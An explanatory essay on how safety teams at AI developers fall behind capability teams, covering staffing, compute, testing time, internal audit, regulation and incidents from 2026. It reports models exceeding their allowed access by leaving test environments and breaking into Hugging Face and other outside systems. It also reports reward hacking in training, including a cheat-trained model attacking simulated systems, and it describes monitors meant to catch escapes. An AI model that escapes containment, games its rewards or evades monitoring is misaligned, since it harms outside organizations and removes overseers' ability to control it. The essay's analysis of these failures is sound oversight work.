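# When capability teams outpace safety teams inside AI organizations

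## What safety teams do at AI developers and how they fall behind

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ capability teams to make models more powerful, more useful or more widely deployed. They also employ people who test those models, secure them and try to make them behave as intended. These people, their tools and whatever authority they hold make up the company's safety function. When capability teams produce work faster than the safety function can check it, the work either waits or goes ahead unchecked. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic was producing training tasks for its models faster than its systems could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

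This problem is older than AI. Wherever one group creates risks and another, called a control function, limits them, someone has to decide how large the control function should be, where it should sit in the organization, and what happens when it can't keep up.

### From training to release

A language model starts as a huge set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It attempts automatically scored tasks in training environments, and behavior that scores well becomes more likely. Employees usually get the model first and use it to write code or run research. If the company releases it, customers get access and staff watch for misuse. The cycle is short, with roughly 110 days between major releases, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal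 audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025).

Alignment researchers try to ensure that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Their work starts with the first training task, because if a model can earn points on a task by cheating, training rewards it for cheating. Anthropic found that training environments with this flaw contribute disproportionately to misbehavior in its models.

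Evaluators run structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. Testers have to bring out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation, because an inadequate test makes a dangerous model look harmless. Schuett (2024) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the people who build a model often test it themselves during training, while a separate team may test it again before release.

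Safeguards staff build barriers to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers that it planned in 2024: rules on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that examines conversations more closely afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a way around the other three. Security engineers guard the model's weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without those barriers. They now also have to contain the models, some of which can break into computer systems.

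Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. Developers that sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, commit to specifying what risk they will accept and using those limits to decide whether to keep developing, selling or using a model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, interprets this to mean that developers can't release a model until every systemic risk is at an acceptable level, though each company sets that level itself.

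Much of this checking happens around the release date, but an AI agent used inside the company can do damage long before any customer sees it. Gomez and colleagues note that outside assessments still largely miss this internal use.

Safety work is not always done in one department. OpenAI dissolved Preparedness, its central team for evaluating catastrophic risks, in 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the blogger Goryachev. Senior staff in separate teams now carry on its biological and cybersecurity evaluations. So the number of people with "safety" in their job title could fall while the amount of checking stays the same, or vice versa.

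### Four measures of falling behind

Suppose reviewers have 400 hours a week and capability teams send them 100 training environments a week, so each environment gets four hours. If the capability teams double their output and reviewers still spend four hours on each environment, the backlog grows by 100 every week. If the company won't wait for the reviewers, half the environments go unchecked. If reviewers insist on checking them all, each gets only two hours. Alternatively, someone with the power to stop work can limit the capability teams to 100 environments a week.

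It takes all four measures to see what is going on, because a manager can improve any one of the first three by letting another get worse. An empty queue, for example, may mean that reviewers are keeping up or that they have started skimming.

The share of work checked is the hardest to measure, because it depends on knowing all the work there was to check. Before its 2026 incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, which was at least a known gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had also published a risk report that left out the platforms on which contractors chat with its models and rate them. Because nobody had listed those platforms as work to check, the percentage checked would not have revealed the omission. Anthropic later revised its estimate of the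 risk at that time from very low to low.

In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". Even with the extra days, some of the evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. A longer interval allows better tests but makes the latest results older, and with capabilities advancing quickly, it is not obvious whether quality or recency matters more.

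The power to stop work is hard to observe until someone uses it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed, in the first version of its policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer pauses while others with weaker protections carry on, and it will not commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, but that is weaker than a duty to pause, and it gives an engineer with a worrying test result less assurance that anyone must listen.

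### What software offers as a comparison, and where it breaks

Software companies faced a version of this problem earlier. Many used to release a product about once a year, with one group writing the program, another running it, and security specialists examining it near the end. Under DevOps, the same team builds and runs the software and releases small changes often, sometimes many times a day. A two-week security review is only a nuisance when releases are yearly, but it can't be done before every release when they are daily. The review becomes a bottleneck, where changes wait or people approve them without properly checking them, because the reviewers can't handle the volume.

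DevSecOps is the attempt to fix this by building security checks into everyday development, for example with a scan that runs each time a programmer submits a change. Companies also tried embedding, which means placing security staff inside the teams whose work they check. Where none of this suffices, security debt piles up: known flaws that nobody has fixed. (The security company Veracode counts only flaws that have stayed open for more than a year.)

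Software is a useful comparison because many organizations went through the change, and there is data on their release frequency, open flaws and repair times. By contrast, only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they choose what to publish.

Testing an AI model differs from testing ordinary software in two ways. First, a programmer can usually say what a program must never do, such as show one customer another's records, and then test for it. A requirement like "be honest" is harder to define. When Anthropic gave a model a reward intended to encourage honesty, the model learned to earn it by adding too many disclaimers. Second, when testers find a fault in a model's behavior, developers can't fix it by correcting a line of code. They retrain the model or add a filter that may not always work.

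Repair is the other weak point, and it gets harder as a model moves from training to release. During training, a developer can discard recent work, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it threw out three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. A company that serves a model from its own computers can still withdraw it or tighten the filters. Once a developer has published the weights, Schuett observes, it cannot take the model back. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Software mistakes can't always be undone either, since a patch does not retrieve stolen data. But a software company can often release a product now and fix it later, and lessons from companies that do so apply poorly to decisions that an AI developer cannot reverse.

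### Five arrangements

A company whose safety teams are falling behind can change who does the checking, what tools they use, or how much they have to check. Most of the options fall under five arrangements.

The traditional arrangement is a central safety team with a gate, a check that work must pass before it can proceed. Schuett argues that because a pause is extremely costly to a developer, the people working on a model have strong reasons to conclude that its protections are good enough. A central team that reports to someone other than the head of the work it checks has fewer such reasons, and it can hold every project to the same standard.

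Embedding safety specialists with the designers gives up some of that distance, but the specialists learn more about the work and can object earlier. They can question a training task the day someone proposes it, whereas a reviewer at the approval stage finds the same flaw weeks later, when a lot of expensive training already depends on the task and the team is reluctant to hear about it.

Safety teams also provide shared tools that make it hard to work unsafely by accident. In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and began requiring training environments to meet an agreed specification. Such tools add little work as the number of jobs grows, because a default setting applies to every job.

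Automated checking uses software, and increasingly AI models, to read transcripts. If capability teams use AI to produce more, reviewers who read at human speed will fall behind. A machine can read every transcript, while people could only read a sample. But some automated systems still depend on people to respond. Anthropic's new monitor, for example, blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a human. If alerts multiply, the humans become the bottleneck again.

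Finally, a company can limit the pace of capability work. The other arrangements work only if someone knows how to do the checking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If he is right, adding reviewers will not help much, because they lack an adequate method, and finding one takes time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection the same week: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This objection is strongest against a long, general halt. It is less persuasive against pauses as short as those companies have already made, such as the two weeks of reinforcement learning that OpenAI committed to forgo after its agents broke into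 another company's systems, described in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

In practice, companies combine these measures. Anthropic used new tools, automated monitors and a freeze within a few months of each other. That may well have been sensible, but it makes it very hard to tell which of them worked.

### The three lines model and internal audit

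A board of directors still needs a way to find out whether the checking works. Its non-executive members serve part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. The standard answer in corporate governance is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, updated in July 2026 in The IIA's *Statements of Position*. The first line does the work and owns its risks; at an AI developer, that means the capability teams and their managers. The second line, which would include most of the safety function, advises, monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, stays out of operations and reports directly to the board. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief auditor tells the board how far to trust that report.

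The European code follows nearly the same plan. The text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu bars the executive who monitors systemic risk from also running research or product development, and requires someone such as a head of internal audit to assure the board that the whole process is adequate. Signatories also commit to giving these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

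Schuett gives three reasons for internal audit. Auditors could find weak practices that everyone else has a reason to overlook, for instance by asking which evaluations nobody ran, or by sitting in on meetings to see whether staff follow the company's safety framework or treat it as a formality. They could also give the board a less flattering picture of the company. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose boss threatens dismissal for speaking up, could report the concern to them.

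He concedes that audits add friction and can delay a release by weeks or months, which he regards as partly a benefit. He also concedes that senior managers find informal ways to pressure formally independent auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. He still concludes that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other industries, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place.

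Gomez and colleagues write that auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response), or the way people make decisions. Audits of the model examine the source of danger most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay current longer, but they can miss a great deal. Before its 2017 breach, for example, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists but reserves the most sensitive material for insiders.

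Auditors can fall behind too. The professional norm is to audit high-risk areas about once a year, and if a major model is released every 110 days, three could come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give more limited assurance, and continuous automated auditing for companies willing to pay for it.

When Schuett wrote, no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit function. That has changed, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, a job advertisement, describes a new audit team that covers AI risks, among other things, and sends its reports to the board and others. Anthropic has a head of internal audit, but the role advertised in Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX* concerns the financial reporting controls that a company needs before it lists its shares. The advertisement doesn't mention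 the company's safety policy, and an auditor could do that job fully without looking at any evaluations.

Outside auditors are harder for managers to influence than internal safety teams. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that business customers and insurers might come to demand independent safety audits. Those auditors would need access to some of a developer's most sensitive material, and each additional person with access increases the risk that the model weights leak.

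## Staffing, computing power and testing time at AI developers

To judge whether a developer gives safety work enough resources, an outsider would want to know how many people do it, how much computing power they get, and how long they have to test each model. No leading developer seems to publish all of this. The available evidence is a columnist's head count, a voluntary survey, and a fair amount of testimony from employees, many of them anonymous or leaving the company.

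### Safety staff

The usually quoted count of safety staff at AI developers comes from Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), in which Olson called it "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Around 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

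The 3.4% figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" is undefined. A researcher studying how to control models that don't exist yet, a tester working on next month's release and a moderator who bans abusive customers all do safety work, but only the tester reduces the backlog of models waiting for evaluation. The 11,000 presumably includes salespeople and lawyers, so the ratio of safety staff to people who build models is higher than 3.4%. Without an earlier count by the same method, it is also impossible to tell whether the share is rising or falling.

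As a company grows, its safety teams must grow at the same rate to keep their share of the staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, an obscure site that repeats press reports. If 200 of the 4,500 worked on safety, OpenAI would need to hire about 155 more safety staff to keep the same percentage.

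A safety team that keeps a constant share of a developer's resources could still fall behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. Each safety researcher then has more to check, unless the safety team's own tools have improved as quickly.

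The companies themselves would be a better source. In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a figure, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how many people were in them. OpenAI's list soon went out of date. It included Preparedness and named Johannes Heidecke as one of two leaders, but by mid-August Heidecke had left and OpenAI was arguing with the press about whether Preparedness still existed.

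The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its letter grades are the opinions of seven outside reviewers. Five of the nine companies completed its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the institute can't verify their answers. But it prints them in full, which makes the survey more useful than the grades. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. xAI did not reply, so the lack of evidence could partly reflect secrecy, though it is consistent with Olson's count of two or three people.

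Head counts also don't show who leaves. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people announced that they were leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". In September, researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind (Huo, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, 2026). These people know the companies far better than any outsider, but colleagues who are less worried are also less likely to speak publicly. Their testimony is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how large it is.

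### Computing power

Safety researchers need computing power as well as staff. Evaluators may run a model thousands of times with different tools and prompts, and alignment researchers often train their own models to see how a fault arises.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. No other developer seems to have made such a specific promise about safety resources.

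OpenAI's 20% pledge covered the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread that computing power over the pledge's four years. The company could have provided a quarter each year or left nearly all of it to the end.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the Superalignment team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, made the same complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team around the same time, less than a year after announcing it, and does not appear to have ever accounted for how much computing power it provided.

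No leading developer currently appears to publish the share of its computing power that it uses for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public, but gives no percentage. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about staff but not about computing power.

The same training run can make a model both more honest and more useful, so a company that wanted to look good could count the whole run as safety work. A developer could avoid this problem by reporting only the computing power its alignment and evaluation teams used, along with how many of their requests it refused. Fortune's sources complained about such refusals, which a percentage would not have shown.

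Money for outside safety work is easier to find. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" and would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. Some of this supports independent testing and safety research. It may do a lot of good, but it doesn't give the people checking OpenAI's next model more computing power or time.

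### Time for testing

The best-known account of rushed testing concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the paper. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

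In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities turned up only after two months of testing. If so, a test lasting a few days could have missed them. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and Heidecke said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up existing tests but helps less with finding capabilities that nobody has thought to look for, which may be why GPT-4's took two months to find.

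For 2026, the institute asked companies how long any outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before its release. OpenAI, for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three". Major releases are about 110 days apart, so even the evaluator with the longest access had less than a fifth of that time.

The figures of six months, one week, a few days and three weeks don't form a trend, because they cover different groups of testers. The Post reported on an internal team, the Financial Times reported on some employees and some outsiders, and the survey covers only the outsider who had the most time. The 2026 answers are compatible with other testers getting only days.

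| Developer and model | Longest outside access before release | When outside testing finished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | More than two weeks, at most three | After broad internal deployment |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | More than two weeks, at most three | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | Before broad internal deployment |
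| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No outside testing described | Not stated |

The table comes from the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so it leaves out models released after that date. OpenAI was using GPT-5.5 widely inside the company before its outside testers finished, so they could not have prevented any harm the model did there. OpenAI says it monitors its internal coding agents with another model, which reads the full record of what they do, including their reasoning, and raises an alarm if it finds a problem. The institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins. This seems right, at least for models that can break into computer systems, since an alarm may come after the break-in.

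How much a tester can learn in two weeks also depends on which version of the model they get. OpenAI and Meta gave at least some outside testers a "helpful-only" model, one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind switched off its safety filters but did not provide a helpful-only model. Refusals can conceal what a model is able to do, so a tester may learn less in the same time. All three companies also limited how many questions testers could ask, though the limits were higher than for ordinary customers.

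If testers run out of time, the public may not hear about it. OpenAI requires outside testers to get approval before they publish results of pre-release testing, and it decides what appears in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Google DeepMind also decides what goes into its own. This control doesn't always distort the findings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report after OpenAI had reviewed it and said the review had not changed its conclusions. But testers who want to work with a developer again have some reason not to complain about the deadline.

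Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. xAI pays people who find security holes in its products, but explicitly excludes problems with how its models behave.

### OpenAI's successive safety teams

Superalignment was one of several OpenAI safety teams with short lives. The company dissolved AGI Readiness, which advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for human-level AI, in October 2024. It disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026. (The date comes from Intelligibberish, though CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* confirms that the team is gone.)

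Preparedness lasted longer but kept changing leaders. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI had moved Mądry to research on reasoning. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team. About five months later, Scandinaro moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself.

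The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. TNW repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) without asking OpenAI for comment, and later added the company's denial. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The spokesperson added that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

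Both sides agree that senior people in different groups now handle different risks. They disagree about whether what remains counts as a team, but it matters more whether the new arrangement works.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the reorganization as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech. This is the usual argument for embedding safety staff in development teams, and TNW adds that warnings sent to a central team can end up simply being filed. In early August, after the change, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability. That restraint is some evidence in favor of the new structure, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the reorganization was only days old, so the assessment behind it may well have begun under the old structure.

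The main objection is that risks combine. OpenAI itself said in its answers to the institute's survey that a model that is very good at hacking becomes more dangerous if it can also work alone for long periods and is inclined to escape or to sabotage research. The experts on hacking and autonomy may each judge the model acceptable even though the two abilities together are not, so somebody has to combine their assessments. If every leader really does report to Jain, Jain can do this, which answers a good part of the objection.

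It leaves open how independent that person is. TNW reports that OpenAI moved safety back into its research division in July, so whoever ultimately supervises the checkers may also be responsible for the models they check. The institute adds that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews the results.

Frequent reorganization also causes problems, whichever arrangement is best. An evaluator who finds something alarming needs to know whom to call and whether that person can stop a release. At OpenAI the answer has changed several times in three years. The Financial Times reported that the reshuffles have frustrated staff, and one source spoke of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention.

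### The October dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no further details.

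The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

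Both accounts could be largely true, because an employer can enforce a genuine confidentiality rule and still frighten everyone else who deals with outside evaluators. Neither the rule nor the messages are public, so outsiders can't decide between the accounts. OpenAI and the researchers each have an interest in their own version, and for now there is no good reason to treat either as established.

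Losing three of about 200 people hardly affects how many evaluations OpenAI can run. The larger danger is that, as the researchers describe, the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Outside evaluators depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look. If those employees now ask a lawyer before answering each question, the evaluators will learn less in the same two or three weeks.

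### Anthropic's roadmap and embedded evaluators

Anthropic publishes the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, and logs every change to it. It does this partly to put pressure on itself, because many of the goals need several departments to cooperate and the company hopes that a public deadline will make them do so. The public version leaves out some sensitive details, but the whole document is available to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

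The log contains a rare documented case of safety projects competing for resources. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of its "moonshot" security research by May 15, 2026. The research consisted of two projects, a trial research environment cut off from outside networks and a way to verify that a model's outputs come from the intended weights. On May 5, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so it could use the same resources to fix many smaller weaknesses in its security, which it expected to do more good.

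That may have been the right choice, since an attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest. In October Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the moonshot goals, although it had put little work into the physical security that an isolated environment would need. The delay therefore lasted about four and a half months. It shows that Anthropic either didn't have the people to do both at once or chose not to assign them. The roadmap doesn't give the number of people or chips assigned to each goal, so a reader can't tell whether capability teams had to give up anything in May.

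Anthropic says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. The log shows no clear breach of this, but it does show that Anthropic dropped goals for other reasons. In May it dropped its plan to set a new goal on data retention, saying other internal processes would provide enough pressure. In October it completed a goal on automated testing early and retired its main alignment goal, which concerned whether its models follow the company's published principles.

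Under that alignment goal, Anthropic had checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun found nothing either. Dropping a redundant check is a sensible way to free up reviewers, provided the check was sensitive enough to find a problem. Anthropic also admits that it tested its arguments for its models' safety less extensively than it had intended. As of October 19, the roadmap had dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment. Anthropic says it is still thinking about which goals would help most.

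Another problem is that the target date for Anthropic's broad security effort, which is important enough to postpone the moonshots, is July 1, 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams as early as the start of that year, when it expects to have met most of its goals.

Public deadlines are still more than most competitors offer, and anyone can check whether Anthropic met them. But Anthropic writes the goals, judges whether it has achieved them and decides when to drop them. To address part of this problem, Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, who would work for an outside organization such as METR but have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares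 them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and wants governments to require it of other developers.

Embedding would ease the time problem. An evaluator who is there all year doesn't need to learn everything in a fortnight, and can ask about a training run while it is still going on. They could also look at things that testing a model wouldn't reveal, such as a refused request for chips or a quietly cancelled evaluation. Independence is harder to secure. A bank supervisor's employer has legal powers over the bank, whereas a company that invites an evaluator in can presumably ask them to leave. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could help, covering who should pay evaluators, what access they need, and how to protect their independence. OpenAI has also promised to let outside monitors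 in, and the three dismissed researchers urged it to keep that promise.

### What the EU code and California's law require

The European code of practice goes further on resources than any American law. Signatories promise staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for risk, and the code also covers the outsiders who test their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, independent evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and other resources, such as computing budgets, staffing and engineering support. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

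People can disagree about what counts as "adequate" or "appropriate". Regulators may reasonably prefer such words to a fixed ratio, because a company could meet a 5% staffing rule by changing job titles. But someone then has to judge each case, with little published information to rely on. Signatories to the code are also expected to define who is responsible for risk at each level. The institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the agreement of its executives. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these duties.

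California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from using their models internally, and give employees a way to report dangers anonymously. The law sets no minimum for safety staff, computing power or days of testing. A company with three safety employees could comply, as long as it followed its own framework and didn't mislead anyone about it.

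Illinois's SB 315 will add a check on that last point. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to determine whether they have met their obligations under the law, including those concerning their own frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Whether the public learns anything about resources will depend on what developers promise in their frameworks. If a developer has promised its evaluators four weeks, an auditor can check whether they got them, but a developer that promised nothing will pass easily.

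## What the incident reports of 2026 say about overloaded review

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that its models had also entered outside organizations' systems during tests. Both companies then published long accounts of what had gone wrong. These accounts are more useful than staffing figures for judging overload, because they show who received particular warnings and what decisions followed. But each company was writing about itself, and neither disclosed how many reviewers it had or how long their queue was.

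### Anthropic's vetting backlog and the April freeze

Anthropic has been building tools to catch cheating in training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose cheating it noticed only late in the process. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every training environment, before and during each run. According to Anthropic, this review had fallen behind by spring 2026. A person had to decide whether each flagged environment had a real problem, and flawed environments turned up faster than staff could fix them or filter them out.

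The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out its real reasons. Engineers traced the mistake to several wrong settings in code that had grown messy over time. More reviewers might have noticed the mistake sooner, but the code would still have needed cleaning up.

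In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software, while the environments' creators tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass certification again before anyone could train a model on it. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from loopholes to tasks that didn't work, and reinstated them only after repair.

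A hiring drive would have been slower than the freeze and probably less effective. With no new environments coming in, reviewers could work through the old ones without falling further behind. The freeze also moved much of the repair work to the people who had built the flawed tasks, who presumably understood them best.

Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It doesn't say how often this happened or whether the reviewers were short of time. Overload can make people dismiss genuine warnings, but so can frequent false alarms. Anthropic's remedy is to tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and make the monitors more precise. It doesn't mention adding reviewers, which suggests that it blames loose standards and false alarms more than a shortage of people.

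To find out how much damage bad training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that it knew allowed cheating. The resulting model attacked simulated systems to get a better score. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, which Anthropic described in September, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and seven other production models never did.

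This is good evidence that vetting matters, since it compares versions of the same model, but it is weaker evidence that the freeze worked. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already testing three months before the freeze, never carried out the simulated attack either. Training on a concentrated set of bad tasks also exposes a model to them much more heavily than a normal mix does, where one task in ten has something wrong with it.

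### The reassigned engineers and the gap they left

In early April, Anthropic's security team similarly decided that security could no longer "operate at a fixed capacity." Claude Mythos had become capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the old access controls could not handle, and new infrastructure kept appearing. The team directed a company-wide security effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary.

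About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams paused work on most new features. That pause probably helped as much as some of the reassignments, because it left fewer new features to protect.

Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Without such criteria, any manager who wants the engineers back can declare the emergency over. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were. It also doesn't say how many of the 150 worked on security and how many on reliability or privacy.

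Even this large effort missed evaluations, especially those run in environments that other organizations had built. Cybersecurity testers use models with some safeguards switched off. In the tests that went wrong, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration being right. Its internal security played no part, so even perfect work by the 150 engineers on Anthropic's own systems would not have prevented these incidents.

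Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents that nobody at the company had noticed when they happened. Staff found them later by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts in which the model had also reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

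Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up nothing else as bad. Within weeks of deciding to look, Anthropic had checked over 3,000 times as many transcripts as it had in July. Its earlier failure to see what was happening in evaluations must therefore have been partly a matter of priorities, since the computing power to read the transcripts was available once it wanted it.

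Human review remained scarce. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents and built a monitor for them. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

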